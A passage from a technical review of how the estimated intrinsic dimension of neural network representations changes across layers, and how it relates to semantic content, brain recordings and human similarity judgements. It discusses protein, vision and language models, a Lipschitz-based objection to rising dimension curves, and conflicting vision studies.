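If seven of a protein's ten nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next, that protein contributes 0.7 to the average overlap. In the protein models, the overlap between successive layers was about 0.5 during the peak, so each layer replaced about half of a typical protein's neighbours. In the plateau after the peak, the overlap exceeded 0.9 in the larger models. In the image models, the overlap changed less abruptly, from about 0.7 to about 0.9.

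A variant of the measure gives the fraction of a point's neighbours that share its label. Like graph convexity, it is high when members of a class lie next to one another. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor, and the researchers excluded close relatives so that similar sequences would not inflate the score. The score rose through the peak, reached about 0.8 in the plateau and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images from 300 ImageNet classes, it was highest about 40 per cent of the way through the network, near the dip in dimension, where it was 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 for the three model sizes, compared with about 0.003 for random neighbours. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that a representation expresses meaning best after the compression, and that the dip can be used to identify the best layer when no labels are available.

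### Abstract content at the peak

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about language in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied Llama 3 8B and similarly sized models from the OPT, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral families, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. They gave the models 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, and applied GRIDE to the last token's vectors at each layer.

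The estimates of intrinsic dimension were in the tens, far below the representations' 4,096 dimensions. They peaked between roughly layers 7 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. When the words of the texts were shuffled, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the only model measured at different stages of training, the peak grew over time. The peak therefore depends on what a model has learned and on whether its input is real language.

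Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors to test what information was available there. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length fell sharply around the start of the peak. Accuracy came close to its maximum within the peak, and mostly stayed there afterwards, on three other tasks: detecting neighbouring words in the wrong order, a noun or verb that did not fit, and clauses in reverse order. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern. The researchers inferred that the high-dimensional phase is where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input.

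They also found that models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better. The correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01) over 15 combinations of model and text collection, but those combinations include only five models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### How far the two readings conflict

In all the studies, abstract information is available after the peak. It also increased during the peak in both the protein and language models. The studies differ on whether the layers at the peak or those in the dip after it are better for finding this information.

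Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and tested meaning with nearest neighbours rather than trained classifiers. The test could matter a great deal. Suppose one coordinate of a sentence's vector is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and thirty other coordinates vary ten times as much. A linear classifier can recover the sentiment perfectly, but a review's nearest neighbours will share its sentiment hardly more often than chance. If a later layer shrinks the other coordinates enough, the neighbours will share the sentiment too, while the classifier does no better than before. So abstract content could appear at the peak but largely determine the distances between vectors only after compression.

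This explanation fits a preliminary test by Valeriani and colleagues on Llama 2 70B, in which sentences had the most neighbours of the same sentiment at the first dip, about 30 per cent of the way through the model. Running both tests on the same vectors would show whether the explanation is right. In comparisons with people, the best layer could also depend on whether a linear transform is fitted first. Unfitted odd-one-out accuracy depends on the existing distances, like the neighbour test, while a linear transform can pick out directions that contribute little to those distances, like the trained classifier.

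### Profiles of newer models

Later language models also show the middle peak. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues found it in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 14B (*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, 2026). Mabrok reports a rise and fall in six smaller models, where the estimated dimension is only 1 to 3 per cent of the number of coordinates (*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, 2026). Kapil and Upla trained a small 12-layer vision transformer and applied TwoNN to its class token (*TGO-II*, 2026). The estimate peaked at layer 8 and then fell substantially.

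The height of a profile depends heavily on the sample of texts, as Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, showed with Qwen3-8B and seven other models. Each of their samples contained 10,000 Wikipedia passages that broke off at a noun, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. Passages that end in the same noun usually have neighbouring vectors. If 400 passages share each noun, a point's 128 nearest neighbours all tend to end in its own noun, and the estimate measures how context changes one word's vector. If only four passages share each noun, nearly all the neighbours end in other nouns, and the estimate measures how different words are arranged. With N passages and k neighbours, the switch begins at

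n = N/k

different nouns, or about 78 in this case. The observed switch matched the formula in all eight models.

Comparing the intrinsic dimension of different word types can give the wrong answer if the number of words and passages isn't controlled. Nouns had higher estimates than prepositions in ordinary text, which contains thousands of different nouns but only a few dozen prepositions. With 25 words of each type and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

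The middle peak appeared in samples on both sides of the switch, so the choice of words did not cause it. A sharper second peak near the output appeared only in samples close to the switch, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Cheng and colleagues had found smaller late peaks in samples where common words could end many passages, so some of those peaks may have the same cause.

### Why the true dimension should not rise

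Schulte and Rügamer's main objection is that these curves cannot show the dimension of the representations at all. It starts from a property of network layers. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for all x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

f never increases a distance by more than a factor of L. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, softmax, pooling, normalisation and residual additions all have this property, and so does any chain of them.

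The neighbour-based estimators all aim at what mathematicians call the pointwise dimension. Around a point of dimension d, the share of the data within a small distance r shrinks like r^d:

d(x) = limit of log(share of data within r of x) / log r, as r goes to 0

A Lipschitz map f with constant L cannot raise the dimension at a point x. Every point within r of x lands within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius r around x. If the share within r of x is r^d, the share within r of f(x) is at least (r/L)^d. L does not change the exponent, so the dimension at f(x) is at most d. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set rather than one point.

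The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network. A constant bias would not explain this, because an estimator that was always 30 per cent too low, for example, would still produce a curve that never rises. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the curves do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms. The theorem still applies to each surface if, as they considered, the data might lie on several separate surfaces, one for each class. When they analysed single ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34, the estimates also rose.

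TwoNN can overestimate the intrinsic dimension of folded data. A thread crumpled into a ball, for example, is still one-dimensional. But if we mark 1,000 random points on a long, tightly packed thread, most points will have their nearest neighbours on other strands, and TwoNN will give a value close to 3. The estimate will approach 1 only if there are enough points that the nearest neighbours lie on the same strand. A network's early layers might fold their data in a similar way.

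The theorem describes the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas the estimates describe the cloud at the distances between sampled points. The objection therefore undermines the claim that the underlying surface gains dimensions in early layers. The cloud could still spread in more directions at the scale of the sample, and Cheng and colleagues had explicitly treated dimension as dependent on scale.

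### Whether the theorem applies to transformers

Attention may be an exception. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, because the sensitivity of one token's output can grow without limit as the other tokens' vectors spread out. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this and restrict the theorem to bounded inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs.

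According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound on L for attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. The theorem holds even when L is large, but a layer with a large L can pull close neighbours far apart, which can change a dimension estimate from a finite sample. Some models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Their layers are discontinuous where the choice of sub-networks changes, but a layer made of finitely many Lipschitz pieces can't raise the dimension either. The objection therefore still holds despite the problem with attention.

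The theorem is harder to apply to last-token vectors, because it requires each layer's cloud to be a function of the previous layer's cloud, and a last-token vector also depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens. Suppose each text has two tokens. The first token's vector is a single number x that differs between texts, and the last token's vector is always 0. If an attention layer adds half of x to the last vector, the last-token vectors go from a single point, with dimension 0, to a line, with dimension 1. The theorem still holds for both tokens together, which go from (x, 0) to (x, x/2) and form a line in both layers.

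The dimension of last-token vectors can thus rise as they gather context, up to the dimension of the whole input. In an extreme case, Osman and colleagues' sample with a single noun, all 10,000 passages end in the same word. In a model like Qwen3, their last tokens therefore start with the same vector, and every later difference comes from the context. A class token also starts with the same vector for every image. The dimension of averages over tokens can rise too, because the average in one layer doesn't determine the average in the next.

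Schulte and Rügamer note that the last token encodes the entire text before it, but they still say the rising curves of language models violate the theorem. The contradiction is real for convolutional networks, where researchers usually analyse a layer's complete output, but this argument doesn't establish one for the transformer profiles of Valeriani, Cheng and their colleagues.

Schulte and Rügamer argue separately that, for text, the true dimension is 0 at every layer, whichever token one uses. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs form a countable set. The vectors it can produce at any layer are therefore also countable, and a countable set has dimension 0.

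This is correct, but it reveals little about the structure the estimates are meant to capture. A stored photograph is also one of a finite number of possible files. Schulte and Rügamer reply that pixels approximate a continuous scene, while no smooth path leads from one word to another. But iGPT turns every pixel into one of 512 colour codes, which it processes as tokens. By their reasoning, a photograph would have dimension 0 in iGPT but not in a ResNet. For both images and text, it seems more useful to describe the cloud at a stated scale.

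### What may drive the curves

Schulte and Rügamer looked for other explanations of the rise, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2. Adding 4 to both gives 5.0 and 5.2, and the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If every point had these ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 25.5.

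The number of coordinates can't explain the growth, because it is the same in every layer of these models. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changed with depth. The lengths of the vectors grew almost in step with the distances, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely cause. But expansion alone is not enough, because multiplying every vector by five would turn distances of 1.0 and 1.2 into 5.0 and 6.0, leaving their ratio and the estimate unchanged. And in the convolutional networks, the vectors mostly became shorter with depth, although the estimates still rose in the early layers.

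The intrinsic dimension estimates most closely matched the entropy of the variance, which is the logarithm of the effective rank that Li and colleagues followed through post-training. The two rose and fell in much the same way in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the curves reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

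*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) offers some support using a linear measure, the number of principal directions needed to reconstruct feed-forward activations. In most of the six language models it tests, the middle layers need the most directions. The profile is also stable across texts. Profiles from Chinese text and five English collections all correlated with one another at 0.94 or above.

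All this evidence comes from curves with similar shapes, which could have a common cause. A direct test would be to whiten the vectors at each layer, giving every direction the same variance, and re-estimate the dimension. Whitening is an invertible linear map, so it can't change the true dimension. If the peak disappeared, uneven variance would be the likely explanation.

### What the estimates are still good for

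Even if an estimate of intrinsic dimension does not give the true dimension, it still measures how much farther away a point's more distant neighbours are than its nearest ones. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) accepts the distinction between an estimator's behaviour and the true dimension, and uses curves of such estimates to study the geometry of representations.

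Comparisons between matched sets of inputs at the same layer are more reliable than comparisons between layers, because the theorem makes no prediction about how two sets of inputs should differ at one layer. Baroni and colleagues compared sentences that differ in difficulty but share most of their words. In one comparison, they joined up to four clauses with either "and" or "that"; using "that" nests each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had clearly higher estimated intrinsic dimension in all six models, usually from around the middle peak onwards.

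Other kinds of difficulty showed different patterns across layers. Sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" are harder for people to process than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences also had higher estimates of intrinsic dimension, but mostly before the peak, and in four models their estimates were lower after it. Sentences with an ambiguous clause had slightly higher estimates than unambiguous ones at most depths.

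Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. Removing a layer generally changed the predictions more for nested sentences than for those joined with "and". In four of the six models, accuracy clearly dropped when the removed layer was within the peak. This is better evidence than the shape of the curve alone that the peak marks important processing, but it does not show that the high estimates themselves matter.

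The estimates can also help in choosing a layer. When Valeriani and colleagues searched for related proteins by nearest neighbour, a layer from the low plateau was about 6 per cent more accurate than the last layer. None of these studies collected human similarity judgements, so it is unknown whether the peak or the dip also identifies the layer that best matches them. In the vision transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues tested, odd-one-out accuracy was highest around the middle, while the estimates in Kapil and Upla's network peaked two thirds of the way through, but this difference may only reflect the different networks. Measuring both intrinsic dimension and agreement with human judgements at every layer of one network would show whether agreement peaks with the estimated dimension or after it.

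## Dimension and the match with human brain activity

Researchers have compared the dimension of a network's representations with recordings of brain activity more often than with similarity judgements. But recordings and judgements reflect different information. A scan of someone looking at a cat also reflects edges and contrasts that hardly matter when the person decides whether the cat is more like a dog or a lamp. The judgement can draw on knowledge that the scanned areas don't contain. A network could therefore predict brain responses well and still disagree with people about which of three objects is the odd one out.

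### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's representations. Researchers present the same stimuli to a person and to a network, and take the vector z for each stimulus at one layer. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, they look for the weights w that minimise

Σ (r − w · z)² + α‖w‖²

where r is the measured response, the sum runs over the training stimuli and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then predict the responses to new stimuli and correlate the predictions with the measurements. Every voxel gets its own weights, and the average correlation over voxels is the layer's score.

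The penalty gives high-variance directions an advantage. A feature a tenth the size needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 100 times as large. Even so, a high score mainly shows that a linear model can predict the voxels from the layer. It doesn't show that distances in the layer resemble distances in the brain or a person's similarity judgements.

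### Layers of language and speech models

Middle layers usually predict brain responses to language better than the last layers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, link this to the peak in intrinsic dimension. They used fMRI scans of three people, who each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from the brains of nine people, who heard one 30-minute podcast. They tested six language models from the OPT and Pythia families and three speech models. They estimated each layer's dimension from 10,000 random text passages or audio clips, instead of the podcasts, to describe the layer's general role.

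The main rival explanation is that brains and language models both predict the next word. The researchers therefore also measured each layer's surprisal, its error in predicting the next word when a linear map connects it to the vocabulary. The table gives Spearman correlations, across layers, with how well each layer predicts brain activity. If next-word prediction were the explanation, the correlations in the surprisal columns should be close to −1.

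| Model | fMRI, dimension | fMRI, surprisal | Electrodes, dimension | Electrodes, surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.97 | −0.15 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.97 | −0.41 |
| OPT 13B | 0.85 | −0.83 | 0.82 | −0.53 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.61 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | −0.39 | 0.88 | −0.60 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.94 | −0.27 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Language models, pooled | 0.88 | −0.63 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
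| WavLM base-plus (speech) | −0.14 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| WavLM large (speech) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Whisper large (speech) | 0.97 | −0.98 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Speech models, pooled | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The layer that best predicted brain activity was within two layers of the dimension peak in every model except OPT 13B, where fMRI prediction peaked four layers later. In a regression that included both dimension and surprisal, surprisal added nothing for fMRI and had about a quarter of dimension's effect for the electrodes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models match the brain because they build up abstract meaning rather than because they predict words.

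The two clear exceptions are WavLM base-plus and Pythia 160M. WavLM base-plus mostly predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which responds more to the sound of speech than to its meaning. For Pythia 160M, the fMRI correlation of 0.33 was not significant, although the electrode correlation was high. In OPT 1.3B, the link with dimension was strongest in the frontal and temporal areas that process language and disappeared near the primary auditory cortex.

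The comparison with surprisal is less decisive than it appears in the table. In the language models, surprisal falls at every layer, so it is little more than a measure of depth, while the accuracy of predicting brain activity rises and then falls. Suppose five successive layers rank 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2 for this accuracy, with 5 the highest. The correlation with a steadily falling surprisal is only −0.3, while the correlation with a dimension curve ranked 2, 3, 5, 4 and 1 is 0.9. Almost any property that peaks in the middle layers would correlate better than surprisal does. The results do count against the idea that the layers closest to the model's prediction are the most brain-like. But training on next-word prediction may still produce the useful middle layers.

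Evidence from training helps to rule out layer position as a trivial explanation for the match between dimension and brain prediction. Cheng and colleagues followed Pythia 6.9B from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. The layer where dimension peaks moved during training and ended up near the layers that best predict brain activity. Across all layers and checkpoints, dimension correlated at 0.96 with fMRI prediction and 0.64 with electrode prediction. Dimension and prediction accuracy both generally grow as a model learns, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other.

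An earlier paper, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), compared linear and nonlinear measures of dimension in four of the models. Effective dimensionality, a linear measure, correlated with brain prediction about as strongly as intrinsic dimension did in the three OPT models (0.82 to 0.94), but its correlation in Pythia 6.9B was −0.05. The number of principal directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance, also a linear measure, had a correlation of 0.86 in Pythia, so ignoring curvature can't be the only reason effective dimensionality failed there. A more likely reason is that effective dimensionality gives very little weight to directions with low variance, which the 99 per cent count includes.

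### Tuning a model on brain data

To go beyond correlations, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to predict brain activity better and checked whether its intrinsic dimension changed. They chose WavLM base-plus, the model that fitted their account worst, and fine-tuned it up to layer 9 on fMRI responses, using a separate copy for each of the three listeners. Brain prediction improved, and intrinsic dimension rose for all three listeners. A linear regression also became better at recovering the current word's meaning, as represented by an older set of word vectors, from the layer.

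In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers instead trained the same layer to reproduce Llama 3 8B's representations of the same input. Brain prediction and semantic content again improved, but intrinsic dimension did not rise, so a layer can get better at predicting brain activity without gaining dimensions. Semantic content rose in both experiments, which makes it a better candidate than dimension for the cause of the improved prediction. Both experiments used a single speech model, so it is unknown whether tuning a language model on brain data would raise its dimension.

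High dimension alone does not give good brain prediction either. Cheng and colleagues gave every word a random vector and passed these vectors through random projections and sine functions to produce high-dimensional representations without any training on language. Raising their dimension improved brain prediction slightly, but the correlation levelled off at about 0.04 once the dimension passed 150. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. Cheng and colleagues describe high dimension as probably a by-product of learning rich features, some of which happen to help predict brain activity.

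### Opposite results in vision

In vision, the older evidence also favoured high dimension. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) studied 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, most of them ResNets. It computed each layer's effective dimensionality from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, after averaging each feature over the image. Layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted recordings from 168 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They also better predicted fMRI responses in a similar area in four people.

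The relationship also held among networks compared at the same layer, so depth did not explain it. It held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It was weaker in most lower visual areas and absent in monkey V1, the first cortical stage of vision.

More directions should help because they give the regression more to draw on. Suppose the brain responds to ten properties of an image. A network that varies along a single direction can predict at most one of them, and only if the direction happens to match. A network with hundreds of directions is much more likely to include some combination that matches each property, and the regression can give the rest little weight. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that, by this reasoning, high-dimensional networks should predict better even if the brain's own representation has few dimensions. They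 also found the advantage with RSA, which involves no fitting, so it doesn't come only from the regression.

Networks with higher effective dimensionality also did better on new categories. The researchers tested the prototype rule on 50 categories that the networks had not seen in training, using the average vector of 50 images as each category's prototype.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found the opposite using a measure of dimension that allows for curvature. They compared trained vision networks, mostly versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt, using fMRI scans of people looking at natural photographs. They estimated intrinsic dimension from each image's nearest neighbours among those photographs. Networks with lower local dimension predicted brain responses better, were easier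 to predict from the most accurate network, and labelled ImageNet images more accurately. These correlations weakened, and some changed sign, when the estimates used larger neighbourhoods and so described the representation more globally.

The relationship with brain prediction was significant in every visual region examined and in all eight participants. (An appendix describes it as positive in each participant, but this contradicts the main text and is probably a mistake.) Adding ResNets, ResMLPs and three vision transformers weakened the correlations somewhat, but they remained significant. Three transformers are too few to show whether the pattern holds for transformers in particular.

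The size of a "local" neighbourhood also varied in this wider comparison, because Yu and colleagues chose the one that had worked best for each outcome. They used 50 neighbours for agreement among models and for ImageNet accuracy, but 1,000 for brain prediction. The evidence that fine local structure matters is therefore weaker for the brain than for the other two outcomes. Choosing the best size for each outcome will also have made all three relationships look somewhat stronger.

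Network size may explain much of the pattern. The logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of −0.76 with local dimension, 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.51 with agreement with another model, and 0.62 with agreement with the brain. If size affected both dimension and agreement, and they had no other connection, the expected correlation between them would be about −0.4 for agreement with another model (−0.76 × 0.51) and −0.5 for agreement with the brain (−0.76 × 0.62). Larger training sets were also associated with lower local dimension and better brain prediction. Yu and colleagues take these results as a geometric account of why scale helps, but lower dimension could equally be a side effect of scale. Comparing networks of the same size and training data would separate the two explanations.

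### Captions of the images people saw

Language models can also predict brain responses to pictures when given descriptions of the pictures. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used 906 photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner, without any text. They collected six captions for each photograph, one written by a person and five by vision-language models, and ran them through five language models. The best caption vectors predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places almost as well as vectors from vision networks did.

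The two best models were text embedders, which are language models trained further to produce one useful vector for a whole text. In both, brain prediction peaked just after the last high-dimensional phase, at layers 26 to 29 in Qwen3 Embedding and 31 to 35 in KaLM Embedding. The podcast results differ only slightly, as fMRI prediction also peaked after the dimension peak in five of the nine models. The electrode results show no such delay, so the order of the two peaks is uncertain.

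The best layer also depended on how the researchers measured the match. When they used RSA instead of an encoding model, the match with face and body areas was best in the middle layers, but the match with place areas was low there and highest near the end of the network.

The dimension estimates in this study are hard to compare with the others because the researchers calculated them from the captions themselves. Each photograph has six captions, so a caption's nearest neighbours may well be the other five for the same photograph. An estimate would then measure variation in wording if it used a few neighbours and variation among scenes if it used many. Osman and colleagues found a similar switch when many passages ended in the same noun.

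### How the results could fit together

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the comparison covers | Measure | Data for the measure | Where brain prediction was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | layers of the same language or speech model | curved | general text or speech | at or near the highest dimension |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | layers of the same text embedder | curved | captions of the test images | just after the last high-dimensional phase |
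| Elmoznino and Bonner | different convolutional networks and their layers | straight | general photographs | at high dimension |
| Yu and colleagues | different vision networks | curved, local | the photographs people viewed | at low dimension |

A higher dimension can go with a better brain score across the layers of each model, but with a worse one across models. Suppose the layers of a small model have dimensions of 10, 20 and 15 and brain scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, while those of a larger model have dimensions of 5, 15 and 10 and scores of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20. Within each model, the score rises with dimension. But the larger model's best layer has a lower dimension than the smaller model's (15 against 20) and a higher score (0.25 against 0.20). In real networks, dimension could likewise reflect the stage of processing when layers of one model are compared, and size or amount of training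 when different models are compared. This could explain why the language results differ from those of Yu and colleagues, though the change from text to images could also be responsible.

It can't explain the conflict between the two vision studies, since Elmoznino and Bonner found their relationship among different networks at the same layer. The difference between curved and straight measures is a more promising explanation. If ten short lines of points each lie far out along their own axis, a point's nearest neighbours are all on the same line, so the local intrinsic dimension is 1. But the ten groups together spread over nine straight directions, so the effective dimensionality is about 9. A network with tight clusters in many different directions would also have a low local dimension and a high effective dimensionality, so both studies could be right. The sign changes that Yu and colleagues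 saw with larger neighbourhoods are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

The regression details may also contribute. Yu and colleagues kept only each network's 300 main directions before predicting brain activity, which removes more variance from a network that spreads it over thousands of directions. Elmoznino and Bonner kept 1,000. They also warn against comparing effective dimensionality across architectures, because normalisation layers can change it without changing what the network has learned. They give this as a reason why Conwell and colleagues, who compared many kinds of network, found no relationship between effective dimensionality and brain prediction.

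The number of directions that matter also depends on the score. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) reports that a network's representational similarity to the brain changes little when only the directions it shares most with other networks, fewer than ten, are kept. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance in brain activity extends over thousands of directions that different people share. The two findings are compatible if a few strong directions largely determine the similarities between images while the weaker ones still carry information. Variance is also an imperfect guide to how much a direction matters. According to *Representation Biases*, how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on the feature's complexity and on how common it is in the data.

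To settle the question, researchers could train vision transformers of several sizes on the same images with the same objective. They would compute local intrinsic dimension, global intrinsic dimension and effective dimensionality at every layer, once from general photographs and once from the test images, and relate all of them to the same brain recordings. If the sign of the correlation between dimension and brain match depends on the measure, it should differ between measures in these networks. If it depends on whether layers or models are compared, it should differ between those two comparisons. Researchers could then test whether dimension itself has any effect by retraining some networks with a penalty that raises or lowers one kind of dimension, while keeping their accuracy equal.

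Elmoznino and Bonner also propose measuring the dimension of the brain's own representation. Researchers would use a high-dimensional network to choose images that vary in as many independent ways as possible, then check whether the dimension of the brain's responses keeps rising or reaches a ceiling.

### Dimension and human behaviour

No study in this literature correlates intrinsic dimension with odd-one-out accuracy or similarity ratings across a set of networks. The closest test across networks uses learning tasks. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people sort THINGS photographs into two categories by trial and error, and another 82 choose between pairs of photographs to collect rewards. The right answer depended on a hidden property, either how metallic, how food-related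 or how animal-related the object was. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalise.

For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a linear model on the photographs a participant had already seen and used its prediction for the next one to predict the participant's choice. They scored the result with

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L is the negative log-likelihood of the choices. If random guessing has an L of 80 and the network's model has 60, R² is 0.25.

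Vision networks with lower intrinsic dimension predicted people's choices better (ρ = −0.32, p = 0.03). The relationship came mainly from networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, and to a lesser extent from networks trained on labels. The score correlated more strongly with the number of training images (0.52) and parameters (0.48), so scale may again explain part of the effect.

Demircan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a more controlled comparison. They used networks trained on the same images with CLIP's objective, SimCLR's objective (which uses no text), or both. At every model size, the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR networks, but the SimCLR networks had lower intrinsic dimension. The gLocal transform lowered dimension in all but one of the networks tested, but improved the prediction of people's choices in only some of them. Lower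 dimension is therefore not enough to improve these predictions, even in tasks built from the THINGS judgements that researchers had used to fit the transform.

The learning score is related to similarity judgements but doesn't replace them. Its correlation with the networks' odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS was 0.54 before fitting and 0.61 after. Its correlation with the networks' agreement with a separate set of similarity ratings was only 0.35.

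The caption study comes closest to a direct test for layers. The participants had also arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen by similarity, and Bavaresco and colleagues compared these arrangements with the caption vectors at every layer. In both text embedders, agreement peaked after the last high-dimensional phase, in the same layers that best predicted brain activity. This supports using the end of that phase to find a human-like layer. But the researchers do not report how strongly dimension and agreement correlate across layers, and the result covers only two models.

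*Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* (2020) tested how many of a network's directions are needed to predict similarity judgements, by passing the vectors of VGG-19 through a small layer fitted to human ratings. Six directions explained 60 per cent of the variance in ratings of animals, and the gains levelled off after 10 to 20. The choice of directions also matters. Principal directions, chosen for their variance alone, explained only 47 per cent for animals, while 64 directions fitted to the ratings explained 64 per cent. A fit can find the right directions even when the vectors vary in hundreds of others, so these results don't mean that a network with only ten dimensions would match people better.
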